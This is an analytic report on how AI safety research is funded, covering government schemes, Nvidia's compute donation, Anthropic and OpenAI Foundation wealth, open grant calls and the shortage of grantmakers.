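In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme that provided most of the university money in McAleese's estimate for 2023. NSF announced $10.9 million for it in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. If that total includes Open Philanthropy's $5 million, almost half of the programme's announced funding is private rather than government money.

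In June 2026, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, announced AI Forge with NSF. The programme covers interpretability (making the workings of AI systems understandable to people), control, and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) presented it as a way to achieve breakthroughs for national security and speed up the use of AI by industry and federal agencies. Research on keeping humans in control of more capable systems is plainly AI safety. Keeping a military system running under attack is further from what most of the field's philanthropic funders support, though the methods may overlap.

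Award totals are public for only three of these schemes: the Alignment Project, the systemic grants and the NSF programme. Their awards add up to about $52 million at Transformer's exchange rate. Coefficient Giving committed nearly seven times as much in 2025 alone. Including ARIA's whole budget, spent or not, would bring the government schemes to about $131 million. These sums exclude spending on AISI's own staff and any safety research supported by ordinary university grants, so governments contribute more than the grant schemes alone.

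### How public money reaches researchers

A private funder can give money to almost any capable person or group. Government schemes limit who can apply, and AI Forge is stricter than most. It accepts proposals only from American universities and military academies. Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, with a letter of endorsement from its administration. The project leader must be a US citizen or permanent resident and must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. Nonprofit research groups and national laboratories can't lead a project.

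By August 2026, 129 universities had joined the programme's forum, so a cycle with that membership could draw at most 129 abstracts. A university with five strong teams can submit only one abstract, even though universities with no strong teams can also apply. These rules reduce the number of people who can lead a team (L in the earlier example) for reasons that have little to do with research skill. They also save the programme's staff from reading thousands of proposals.

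Universities also charge research grants for overheads such as buildings and administration, and AI Forge's $1.5 million limit includes these charges. If a university added 50 percent to the direct costs of research, a $1.5 million award would leave $1 million for the research itself. By comparison, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds some safety research, capped overheads at 10 percent in its 2026 call. But AI Forge provides computing power separately, which makes its awards worth more than $1.5 million to teams that run large experiments.

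The size of the programme is uncertain. In its first request for information, DARPA expected several awards per cycle, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. Five awards at the later limit of about $1.5 million would cost about $7.5 million. AI Forge had no active projects in August, and by November its *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed research topics for a second cycle but no awards. Abstracts for that cycle were due on 6 November, and grants would again be about $1.5 million over one year. One year is short for a university team, because a doctorate takes several years and a new researcher may need months to arrive.

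Public schemes are not always slower than private ones. AISI planned to give Alignment Project applicants a decision eight to ten weeks after the first deadline, although it did not announce the awards for another three months. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its calls for training programmes and events, and Schmidt Sciences has taken longer than that on two of its 2026 calls. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average for grants of up to $20,000, but it is usually judging one person or a small project. Universities may add delays after a decision because they have to sign contracts and hire staff.

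Fixed budgets probably matter more than speed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could far exceed its forecast for 2026 because its two donors agreed to provide the extra money. Officials who run a public scheme usually cannot increase its budget this way, so a year with unusually good applications leads to more rejections rather than more research. The Alignment Project got around this limit by finding new partners.

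### New researchers, or the same ones?

AISI set out to attract newcomers to alignment. In its call, published on the government's grants site as UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it welcomed people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject and sought experts from other fields who might never have considered it. The 60 winning projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

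AISI described three of the projects in detail, and two of them suggest that it reached people new to the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape behaviour, will apply their methods to controlling AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The third grant supported people already in the field, since it went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to build safer AI. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. AISI had other reviewers assess the proposals, so this overlap isn't evidence of favouritism, but it does show how often the same few people both advise funders and receive grants.

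AISI chose these three examples to illustrate the range of its portfolio, so they are a poor guide to the other 57. Better evidence would come from checking what each winner had published on AI safety before the award, and whether they were still working on it two years after the money ended. AISI has published the full list of winners, so their earlier publications can be checked now, but it is too early to know who stayed in the field. The number of institutions that applied suggests wide interest, but it doesn't measure how many applicants were new or how many simply renamed existing work.

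Even a newcomer to the field may add less labour than a new full-time researcher. A professor who leads an AI Forge project could meet its rules by giving it one day a week, while students and junior researchers do most of the work. A count of newly funded professors would therefore overstate the immediate gain in research capacity. The projects may still help the field over time, because some of those students will stay in it.

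AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of these recruits may have moved from commercial work into safety research, which would add to the field, but any who already worked on safety left vacancies at their previous employers.

### Nvidia's gift of computing power

In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would donate computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years, or $50 million a year, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision). At face value, the donation is much larger than the government schemes, and one year of it is worth more than the whole Alignment Project.

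The gift gives researchers access to computers through Nvidia's cloud partners in Britain, but they can't use it to pay salaries or rent offices. Teams that already have good staff and run large experiments may benefit a great deal, and could spend the money they save on hiring, while those without an experienced leader will gain little.

The $250 million figure is also Nvidia's own valuation, and neither its announcement nor CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* explained the price behind it. If an hour on one chip costs $4, a $50 million allowance would buy 12.5 million hours, enough to run about 1,400 chips all year. At $2 an hour, it would buy twice as much. Nvidia's cost could be well below either price because it makes the chips, and the market value of an hour on today's chips will probably fall before the five years end.

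Some of the research may also be only loosely related to safety. Most of the computing power is for the wider British safety and security community, but an unstated share will support work with three university groups. One group, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI systems and easier ways to develop and deploy them. Nvidia says the computing power will serve safety and security research, but a project that makes AI agents more reliable can also make them more useful to Nvidia's customers.

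## How much AI-company wealth has been promised, and when can it be spent?

Shares in AI companies could bring far more money to AI safety than all the private grants and government schemes described so far. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company, its employees and its seven co-founders have promised shares worth about $250 billion, at the offer price of $83, to charity or other public purposes. The OpenAI Foundation had holdings worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. By comparison, Manifund's list of AI safety funders came to $1.85 billion for 2026. But the promises cover every cause the donors care about, the largest promise is not binding, and Anthropic's employees and co-founders cannot transfer most of their shares before the spring of 2027.

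### What Anthropic's promises are worth

TechCrunch put the total at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Its estimate covers the shares employees have pledged to charity, the shares Anthropic will add to match those pledges, and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company set up with its own shares. It leaves out the co-founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their personal shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offer price.

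TechCrunch used a price of about $95 a share. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) repeats the calculation at two lower prices. The table below splits the totals into their parts and adds the co-founders' pledge. Dividing each dollar estimate by the share price it uses gives the approximate number of shares for employees and co-founders.

| Promise | Shares | At $83 (offer price) | At $87.64 (23 November) | At $95 (TechCrunch's price) |
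|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847m | $70bn | $74bn | $80bn |
| Employees' pledges | about 240m | $20bn | $21bn | $23bn |
| Company match | about 560m | $46bn | $49bn | $53bn |
| **TechCrunch's total** | about 1.65bn | $136bn | $144bn | $156bn |
| Co-founders' pledge | about 1.35bn | $112bn | $118bn | $128bn |
| **Total with co-founders** | about 3.0bn | $248bn | $262bn | $284bn |

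Each $1 change in the share price changes the full total by about $3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, which reduced the value of the promised shares by about $71 billion. That is almost 40 times what Manifund expected its listed funders to give to AI safety in all of 2026.

The 3.0 billion shares in the table are about 18 percent of Anthropic. The company itself counts roughly 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the "public good", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The employee figures are the least certain because they rest on TechCrunch's estimates.

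### When Anthropic's shares can move

Anthropic has already contributed 846.8 million shares, or 5 percent of the company, to the Public Benefit Fund, according to its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. But the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the shares have only moved to a subsidiary, and Anthropic has announced no timetable for giving them away. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, but that rule doesn't apply to a company's subsidiary. If it did, the fund would have to distribute about $3.7 billion a year at the 23 November share price.

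Anthropic has not yet said who will choose the fund's recipients, though it promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. Until then, whoever controls Anthropic also controls the fund. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's board. The co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on anything put to stockholders, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

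Anthropic said it might use the fund to make large donations to traditional nonprofits or to give money directly to particular groups of people, and gave the effect of AI on jobs as an example. It has ruled out political donations and lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. The board may add another 2 percent of the company to the fund for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50 a share and would be worth more than $40 billion.

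Employees' gifts should reach charities sooner. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each share a newer employee pledges. TechCrunch's figures give an average of 2.3 matching shares per pledged share, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher rate. The average pledge would be almost $9 million, though early employees with large holdings probably account for much of the total. A gift becomes irrevocable once the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants later.

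The timing depends on the lock-up, the period after a listing when insiders may not sell or transfer their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day and another 35 percent after the company's first quarterly results. After that, they must schedule each sale in advance, and many will have to wait 60 days between planning a sale and making it. An Associated Press story carried by KSL said many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the spring.

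These accounts fit the staged schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, which comes from a version of the prospectus issued before Anthropic enlarged the offering. Under that schedule, insiders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes just after first-quarter 2027 results or after 180 days (the 180th is 17 May 2027), whichever is earlier. Such large releases could lower the share price just as employees become free to give, reducing the value of their gifts.

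Some employees had sold shares privately before the listing, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, so they could already give cash.

The co-founders' pledge is the least binding of the promises. In the S-1, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the co-founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They also face the longest lock-up, until 18 November 2027 or just after that year's third-quarter results, whichever comes first. An exception lets them transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings around the time of the large spring release. If $112 billion is 80 percent of what they own, their holdings are worth $140 billion at the offer price, and they could transfer about $40 billion of that by mid-May.

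Co-founders with cash can give sooner. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the listing that at least one of them would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid out

The OpenAI Foundation can make grants without waiting for a lock-up to end. It received a 26 percent stake when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. By the end of that year, it held about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's shares had no public market price then, so the total is an estimate. The foundation's board is responsible for both the grants and the company.

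The OpenAI Foundation made its largest promise in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience without saying when it would spend the money. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported in March that the foundation aims to grant $1 billion within a year. That is about 0.6 percent of the value of its holdings.

The foundation seems to have met this goal early, at least in commitments. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from 4 December, reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. In all of 2025, the foundation gave about $41 million.

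Almost none of the foundation's 2025 money went to AI safety. Observer reported that $40.5 million went to 208 nonprofits through a programme for community organisations. The foundation gave much less in 2024, but about a quarter of that year's giving went to two safety grants: $1 million for an AI safety fund, and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling very advanced AI.

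Several of the large grants the OpenAI Foundation has announced in 2026 are also for causes other than AI safety. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) named 163 nonprofits that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI.

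Most of the money AI safety groups can hope for is in the AI resilience programme. In June the foundation was finalising grants worth more than $130 million, but without a list of them, outsiders can't tell whether this money is among the sums already paid, or how much of it is for model safety rather than the programme's other aims. If $130 million is the programme's full share, it is about 13 percent of the $1 billion. Manifund's higher estimate of $250 million for 2026 would be 25 percent.

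The programme also has few staff. Manifund found three named staff members, and in August the foundation described the team as "still small". By November it was hiring a programme officer for model safety, but safety groups still had no way to apply. Groups the staff do not already know have little chance of funding, however much the foundation owns.

### How much could reach AI safety?

Nan Ransohoff, the head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the wealth of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy across all causes. The estimate, which the Associated Press called "napkin math", is based on the companies' valuations and what people intend to give, so it holds only if the valuations last and the donors give what they intend to.

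The estimate also depends on donors giving quickly. Anthropic's promised shares, at the 23 November price, and the OpenAI Foundation's holdings are together worth about $430 billion. If the whole $37 billion came from these two sources, almost 9 percent of the $430 billion would have to be given away each year. The foundation's first $1 billion is far below that rate. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that AI's dangers and promise should make these donors act more urgently than earlier ones, but he said that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

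Nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. If the full $37 billion a year appeared, a 5 percent share would be $1.85 billion, enough to double Manifund's total for 2026. A 1 percent share would be $370 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025.

Many other causes will compete for the money. Anthropic's employees have shown interest in global health and animal welfare, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influences many technology donors, sees a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Anthropic's other recent commitments include $400 million for work outside technical safety research: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco area.

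Some of the competing charities can also grow more easily than AI safety groups. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for what might slow its growth. Recipients need mobile phones to get their payments, so it raised investment for a supply chain to provide many more phones, at about $15 each. With enough phones, it can use more money largely by reaching more households. A safety research group that wants to double in size needs people who can lead new projects, and it can't get many of them simply by spending more.

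Tax rules may bring money into charitable accounts well before it reaches any working charity. An American who gives long-held shares to a donor-advised fund can usually deduct their market value and avoid tax on the gain. An employee who sells a lot of stock in 2027 will have an unusually high income that year, and so a strong reason to make a deductible gift before the year ends. But the account has no annual payout requirement, so the employee can take years to choose the charities. Adam Nash expects these younger donors to give more quickly than earlier generations did, though he has a commercial interest in the accounts because he runs Daffy, a provider that works with Anthropic.

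Donors who are new to large-scale giving may rely heavily on advisers. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks his contacts with philanthropic advisers may matter more. AI safety is well placed to attract these donors because two of its main funders also advise donors. Longview advises people who give at least $1 million a year, and Coefficient Giving is recruiting those who give more than $250,000. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed a managing director to expand this work. Both organisations also advise on other causes, so some of the donors they recruit will choose those instead.

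The co-founders can revoke their pledges, so a safety group that hires staff in expectation of the money takes a serious risk. The Future Fund's grantees had approved grants in 2022 and still lost some of the money, and a group counting on the co-founders would have even less to rely on. Coefficient Giving acted on the same expectation more safely in July 2026, when it raised its commitment to GiveWell's charities partly because it expected much more funding for such work in future. It can spend its existing money faster and leave later needs to the new donors. If those donors never appear, it will have less to give later, but its present grantees will still have been paid.

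### Would safety groups depend on the companies they judge?

Some safety groups test AI companies' models, and others argue for laws that would restrict the companies. Critics worry that these groups would hesitate to publish damaging findings if most of their money came from the companies' shares, even if donors never interfered. An Anthropic employee may sincerely prefer research that makes Claude safer to a campaign to halt its development. If most of the employees who give have that preference, campaign groups will grow more slowly than research groups, and new groups will learn which kind of work attracts money.

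The danger depends partly on how much of the field's money comes from Anthropic's wealth. If 5 percent of Anthropic's promised shares went to AI safety over ten years, at the 23 November price, the field would get about $1.3 billion a year. That would be roughly two-fifths of its funding if other grants stayed at Manifund's 2026 total. At 1 percent, Anthropic's wealth would supply about an eighth.

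It also matters who gives the money. A grant from the Public Benefit Fund would come from Anthropic itself, while employees give as individuals, and some may disagree with the company. But many will still own Anthropic shares after they give, and their pledges also give them influence over the company. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that employees have special shares with votes on certain matters but no claim on profits, and that the number of these shares depends almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. The Public Benefit Fund's own shares have no votes.

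Some company money goes to controversial work. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The gift is some evidence against the fear that Anthropic will support only research that helps its products. But it also means that an AI company is funding a campaign about rules that would bind both it and its competitors.

A wider range of donors would reduce the dependence. Shorb said that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects moderately wealthy donors to play a large part. Older foundations' money does not come from AI companies' founders or staff. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) lists Ford, MacArthur and Mellon among the backers of Humanity AI, but that coalition is not a substitute for a funder of technical safety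 research.

The field's existing donors are less independent of Anthropic than this argument requires. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna said the two had moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. That removes a personal financial motive, but the value of the nonprofit's stake still depends on Anthropic's success.

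Astralis Foundation has the strictest known policy on accepting donations among the funders on Manifund's list. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy, and no single donor dominates its budget. This protects its grantees from the most obvious pressure but excludes Astralis from the largest new source of money. Even if it reaches its planned $100 million for 2026, that would be only about 5 percent of Manifund's total, so few groups could fund themselves from such money alone.

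Coefficient Giving's policy on equity addresses a narrower conflict. Coefficient Giving also invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in these companies. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient Giving has no financial interest in companies its AI policy grants might affect. The malaria charity reports that these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the shares may be worth much less. Manifund describes the policy as covering only Coefficient Giving's own investments. It would not stop Anthropic employees from becoming the main funders of a group that evaluates Anthropic, even if they chose that group on Coefficient Giving's advice.

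## Do open calls run short of good applications or of money?

In an open call, a funder announces a sum of money and invites anyone eligible to apply. Calls are therefore a good way to test the complaints that funders and applicants make about each other. If money is scarce, the funder should run out before it has funded all the good projects, and if good applications are scarce, it should have money left over. Few funders publish enough about their calls to show which happened, and one of the largest calls for technical safety research is among the least documented.

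### The $40 million call of 2025

Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million over five months through its *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research. The request covered 21 research areas, from experiments on whether AI models pretend to share their developers' goals to theories of why models behave well in some situations and badly in others. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund anything from access to commercial models to a new research organisation, and it expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million.

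Open Philanthropy said it could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* (2025), the staff's announcement of the call, described the call as partly "an experiment to understand the demand for funding in AI safety research". Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff encouraged people to send even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant.

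Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the results of that experiment, including how many people applied, how much it awarded through the call, or what its staff thought of the proposals. Its grants for technical research rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025. That increase could include the full $40 million, but it also includes grants made outside the call.

It is also unclear which of the 21 areas drew few good proposals. Counting the grants in each area would only partly answer this, because Open Philanthropy's staff had marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three others: new designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new ways to align systems far more capable than people. If those three areas received few grants, the higher bar could be as much the reason as a lack of good proposals. Open Philanthropy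 also acknowledged that it had leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew.

The call closed to applications on 15 April 2025, but the form stayed open for another three months for people whom staff had asked to revise and resubmit. Staff had evidently seen some proposals that were promising but not yet good enough, which is a small clue about the quality of applications. They also warned other late applicants to expect a high bar and slow replies, since most of the team had moved on to later stages of the process. Staff time was therefore already tight, regardless of the budget.

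Coefficient Giving closed a different call, its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, early on 25 January 2026. Its stated reason was to free staff for more active grantmaking. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its AI teams, was almost certainly referring to this call when he wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organisation had to close one for that reason. The technical call had ended nine months earlier.

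The governance call had no announced budget. Coefficient Giving intended to fund every application above its general bar, and had hoped to keep the form open indefinitely. It was pleased with the applications it had funded, but Muehlhauser wrote that many critical gaps remained for which it had received no good applications. The new projects he wanted included a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

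Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, concluded that Coefficient Giving had lots of money and too few obviously strong applicants. That is a fair reading of the governance call, though it relies on the funder's own account of its applicants.

### Why a low success rate is weak evidence

Several other funders have published low success rates. The platform grantmaking.ai, which is housed at Manifund, gave away $1 million in the summer of 2026. It funded 33 of 581 applications, or 5.7 percent, according to Manifund. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a much smaller programme, funded eight of more than 100. At most 7.5 percent of applicants to UK AISI's Alignment Project succeeded. The blogger Scott Alexander's grants programme, which supports projects in many fields, funded 42 of 654 applications, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

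A rate of 5.7 percent doesn't show whether a funder was short of money or of good applications. The funder could have received 300 good applications and had enough money for only 33, or received only 33 good applications and had enough money for 100.

Applying also takes little time. Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on an expression of interest for its governance call, and BlueDot Impact's form for grants of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes. Grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million, or about $1,700 per application. Even someone with a tenth of the average chance of success could expect about $170, which may be worth an hour or two of work. Larger grants and shorter forms will therefore attract more weak applications and lower the success rate, even if the number of good projects stays the same.

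The same project often appears in several funders' figures. Lightcone Commons imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and the manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund has encouraged applicants to post their proposals on three platforms. If 100 projects each applied to four funders and each received a grant from one of them, the funders would report an average success rate of 25 percent, even though every project was funded. Applicants to grantmaking.ai could also submit several proposals from one account, so its 581 applications may come from fewer than 581 people.

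AI models have made applications even easier to write. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (2026), Max Harms, the Corrigibility Research Fund's only manager, described applications that people had obviously written with AI, and suspected that some came from AI agents whose owners had simply told them to get money. Coefficient Giving now automatically filters out submissions to Project Tailwind, its call for people to start new safety organisations, if they appear AI-generated.

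AI's effect on the number of applications is less clear. Alexander's programme received 656 applications in its first round, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results*, and 654 in 2025, so AI-assisted writing had not visibly increased the number there. AI may have changed the quality of applications more than their number, or its effect on the number may have come later. Neither Harms nor Coefficient Giving has given a count of AI-written applications.

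The success rate also depends on which applications are counted. The organisers of grantmaking.ai screened out 143 of the 581 applications, and 7.5 percent of the remaining 438 won grants. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications. If all the grants went to endorsed applications, 36 percent of those succeeded. The same funder could therefore look generous or very short of money, depending on which rate it reported.

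### Better evidence

Three outcomes are more informative than a success rate, although each can mislead.

| What happened | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder turned down projects it thought good enough | Too little money | Too little time to check them, a conflict of interest, or another funder likely to pay |
| The funder had money left at the end | Too few good applications | Slow reviews or a change of plans |
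| The funder gave more than it had announced | More good applications than expected, and money to pay for them | A lower bar or a cautious first estimate |

Funders can reject good applications for reasons other than a lack of money. Alexander wrote that many applicants he rejected in his 2025 round had great ideas, but he turned some down because he couldn't evaluate the idea in enough depth or had a complicated conflict of interest. Muehlhauser wrote that groups Coefficient Giving rates highly may still be short of money. A group may want to rely less on one funder, its extra spending may be useful but below the funding bar, or its request may be waiting for someone to investigate it. Extra money would reduce a group's reliance on one funder if it came from a new donor, and would pay for spending below the bar if it led the funder to lower that bar, but it would do little for requests awaiting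 investigation.

The chief executive of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) admitted that confusion in its main 2026 round, and a backlash from some evaluators, meant that some applications the evaluators had recommended never received funding through that round. SFF was not short of money. It had expected to recommend $2 million to $4 million in one of the round's three tracks, but it recommended $31.2 million in that track. This is some evidence that it found more good projects than it expected, but a second donor had also joined the round, so the original estimate may have been too low.

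Money can also go unspent for reasons unrelated to the quality of applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed in February 2026, and the organisation then told applicants that it expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced. It did so because it was closing its whole forecasting fund.

A clearer example of a shortage of money comes from a neighbouring field. The European AI Fund supports civil society groups that work on the social effects of AI. Its *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* explains that the fund planned three cut-off dates but had to close the call after the first, because it had already allocated the entire budget. The fund had enough acceptable applications to use all the money, but an outsider would need to know about the best rejected applications to judge how much good a larger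 budget would have done.

The Long-Term Future Fund once published *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes, in fictionalised form, grants that the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. Donors could use it to see what kind of project their money would support. Similar lists for the 2025 and 2026 calls would be far more useful than another set of success rates.

### Schmidt Sciences' late decisions

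None of these tests yet works for the three calls that Schmidt Sciences closed in 2026, which covered the science of trustworthy AI, interpretability, and the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact. It ran the third call with Google DeepMind, the UK research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org. Together they offered up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years.

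Schmidt Sciences had still named no recipients by November and had published no application figures. The delay may have an ordinary cause, since Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor. Reviewers may also have struggled to find good proposals. Decisions on the third call were not due until the autumn. Even if the funders award much less than $10 million through that call, it will be weak evidence of poor applications, because $10 million was only the maximum they promised.

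### Did grantmaking.ai leave good projects unfunded?

The grantmaking.ai round seems to have been limited more by money than by good applications. Its donor, Anton Makiievskyi, put up $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and the organisers gave all of it away. If every grant went to an endorsed project, another 58 endorsed projects got nothing. At the round's average grant of about $30,000, funding them would have cost roughly $1.8 million.

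How bad that is depends on what the endorsements meant. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) lists three reviewers: Gavin Leech, a co-founder of the research group Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated more than $1.5 million. Leech said he was looking for critiques, tests of AI models and "weird maybe-cool ideas", so he might have applied different standards from the other two. The platform is also meant to bring projects to the attention of other donors, so a reviewer could reasonably endorse a project that deserved a closer look without believing it should get some of the $1 million.

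The figure of 58 is also uncertain because the organisers had planned to let the best commenters on the platform give away $100,000 of the money. If some of those grants went to projects without an endorsement, more than 58 endorsed projects missed out.

Abramovitch's other work gives some reason to doubt that all of these projects were ready for funding. He also leads the Falcon Fund, a rolling call on Manifund with $500,000 to give, mostly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000. By 29 September, two months after the grantmaking.ai round, the fund had made only five grants, worth $140,000, and he was asking for more proposals. The remaining $360,000 could have funded about 12 of the unfunded endorsed projects at the earlier round's average grant of about $30,000. Some of those projects may have found money elsewhere or been too small for his fund. But it seems unlikely that he would still have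 been looking for proposals in September if he had seen dozens of excellent projects in July.

The organisers wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that they aimed to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. That would have covered the 58 projects within two months. They published a retrospective in August, but by November they had not announced a second round. It isn't clear whether they lacked donors, time or confidence in the first round's results. They promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public, so outsiders can read the endorsed proposals and judge them for themselves.

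### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The best evidence that good projects went unfunded comes from the smallest call. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms offered at least $200,000 for the year, about half in grants and half in prizes. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and Harms also includes a tendency to point out its own flaws. He planned to spend $50,000 to $150,000 on the first round of grants, and applicants asked for about $2.5 million.

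Harms read every application and initially rated about 75 percent as not promising, 15 percent as promising and 10 percent as very promising. He then had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assess 93 of them separately, and reviewed many of the cases where its assessment differed from his. Claude's assessments led him to downgrade about 9 percent of the applications and upgrade about 4 percent. In the end he considered roughly one in five, or about 20 applications, promising or better.

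Harms funded eight of them, for a total of $132,000. In his announcement of the winners, *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, he wrote that there were "many more applicants that I thought were worthy of funding". If the remaining dozen each asked for about $30,000, the average request, the fund would have needed another $360,000. Its grants averaged $16,500. Harms may have been stretching a small budget, though he also preferred applicants who asked for less.

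This is stronger evidence than the grantmaking.ai endorsements because the person who judged the applications also had to decide where the money went. But it depends on one man's judgement in his first attempt at grantmaking, and he was inviting other funders to support the projects he had turned down. The sum is also tiny for the field. If Coefficient Giving commits $1 billion in 2026, it will commit $360,000 every three or four hours on average. The field had enough money for these projects even though the fund that had read their applications did not.

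Harms had too little money for the good proposals he received, and he also received too few on some of the most promising subjects. Almost nobody proposed philosophical work on corrigibility, attempts to define it mathematically, or research on whether training a model to be corrigible might harm the model itself. Many applicants wanted to test whether current AI models are corrigible, which he considered easy and not very interesting.

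Applications could also improve after a call opened. Harms wrote that several eventual winners had first sent him ideas that he gently rejected, then returned with much better ones. Open Philanthropy's requests to revise and resubmit and the Alignment Project's help for shortlisted teams served the same purpose. Such feedback can make a weak application fundable, but it takes reviewers' time. Coefficient Giving planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest in its governance call, because it expected many and had limited staff.

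## Are there too few people to make the grants?

Coefficient Giving closed its governance call because its staff had limited time, and some of its grantmakers (who investigate, recommend or create grants) think the same shortage is holding back the whole field. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years. He argued that most of that money was held up because very few advisers could find and check projects. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If nobody filled the job, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

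Julian Hazell had made a similar case that spring, after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If 30 to 60 people move $1 billion a year, each handles $17 million to $33 million on average, which roughly fits Muehlhauser's lower figure.

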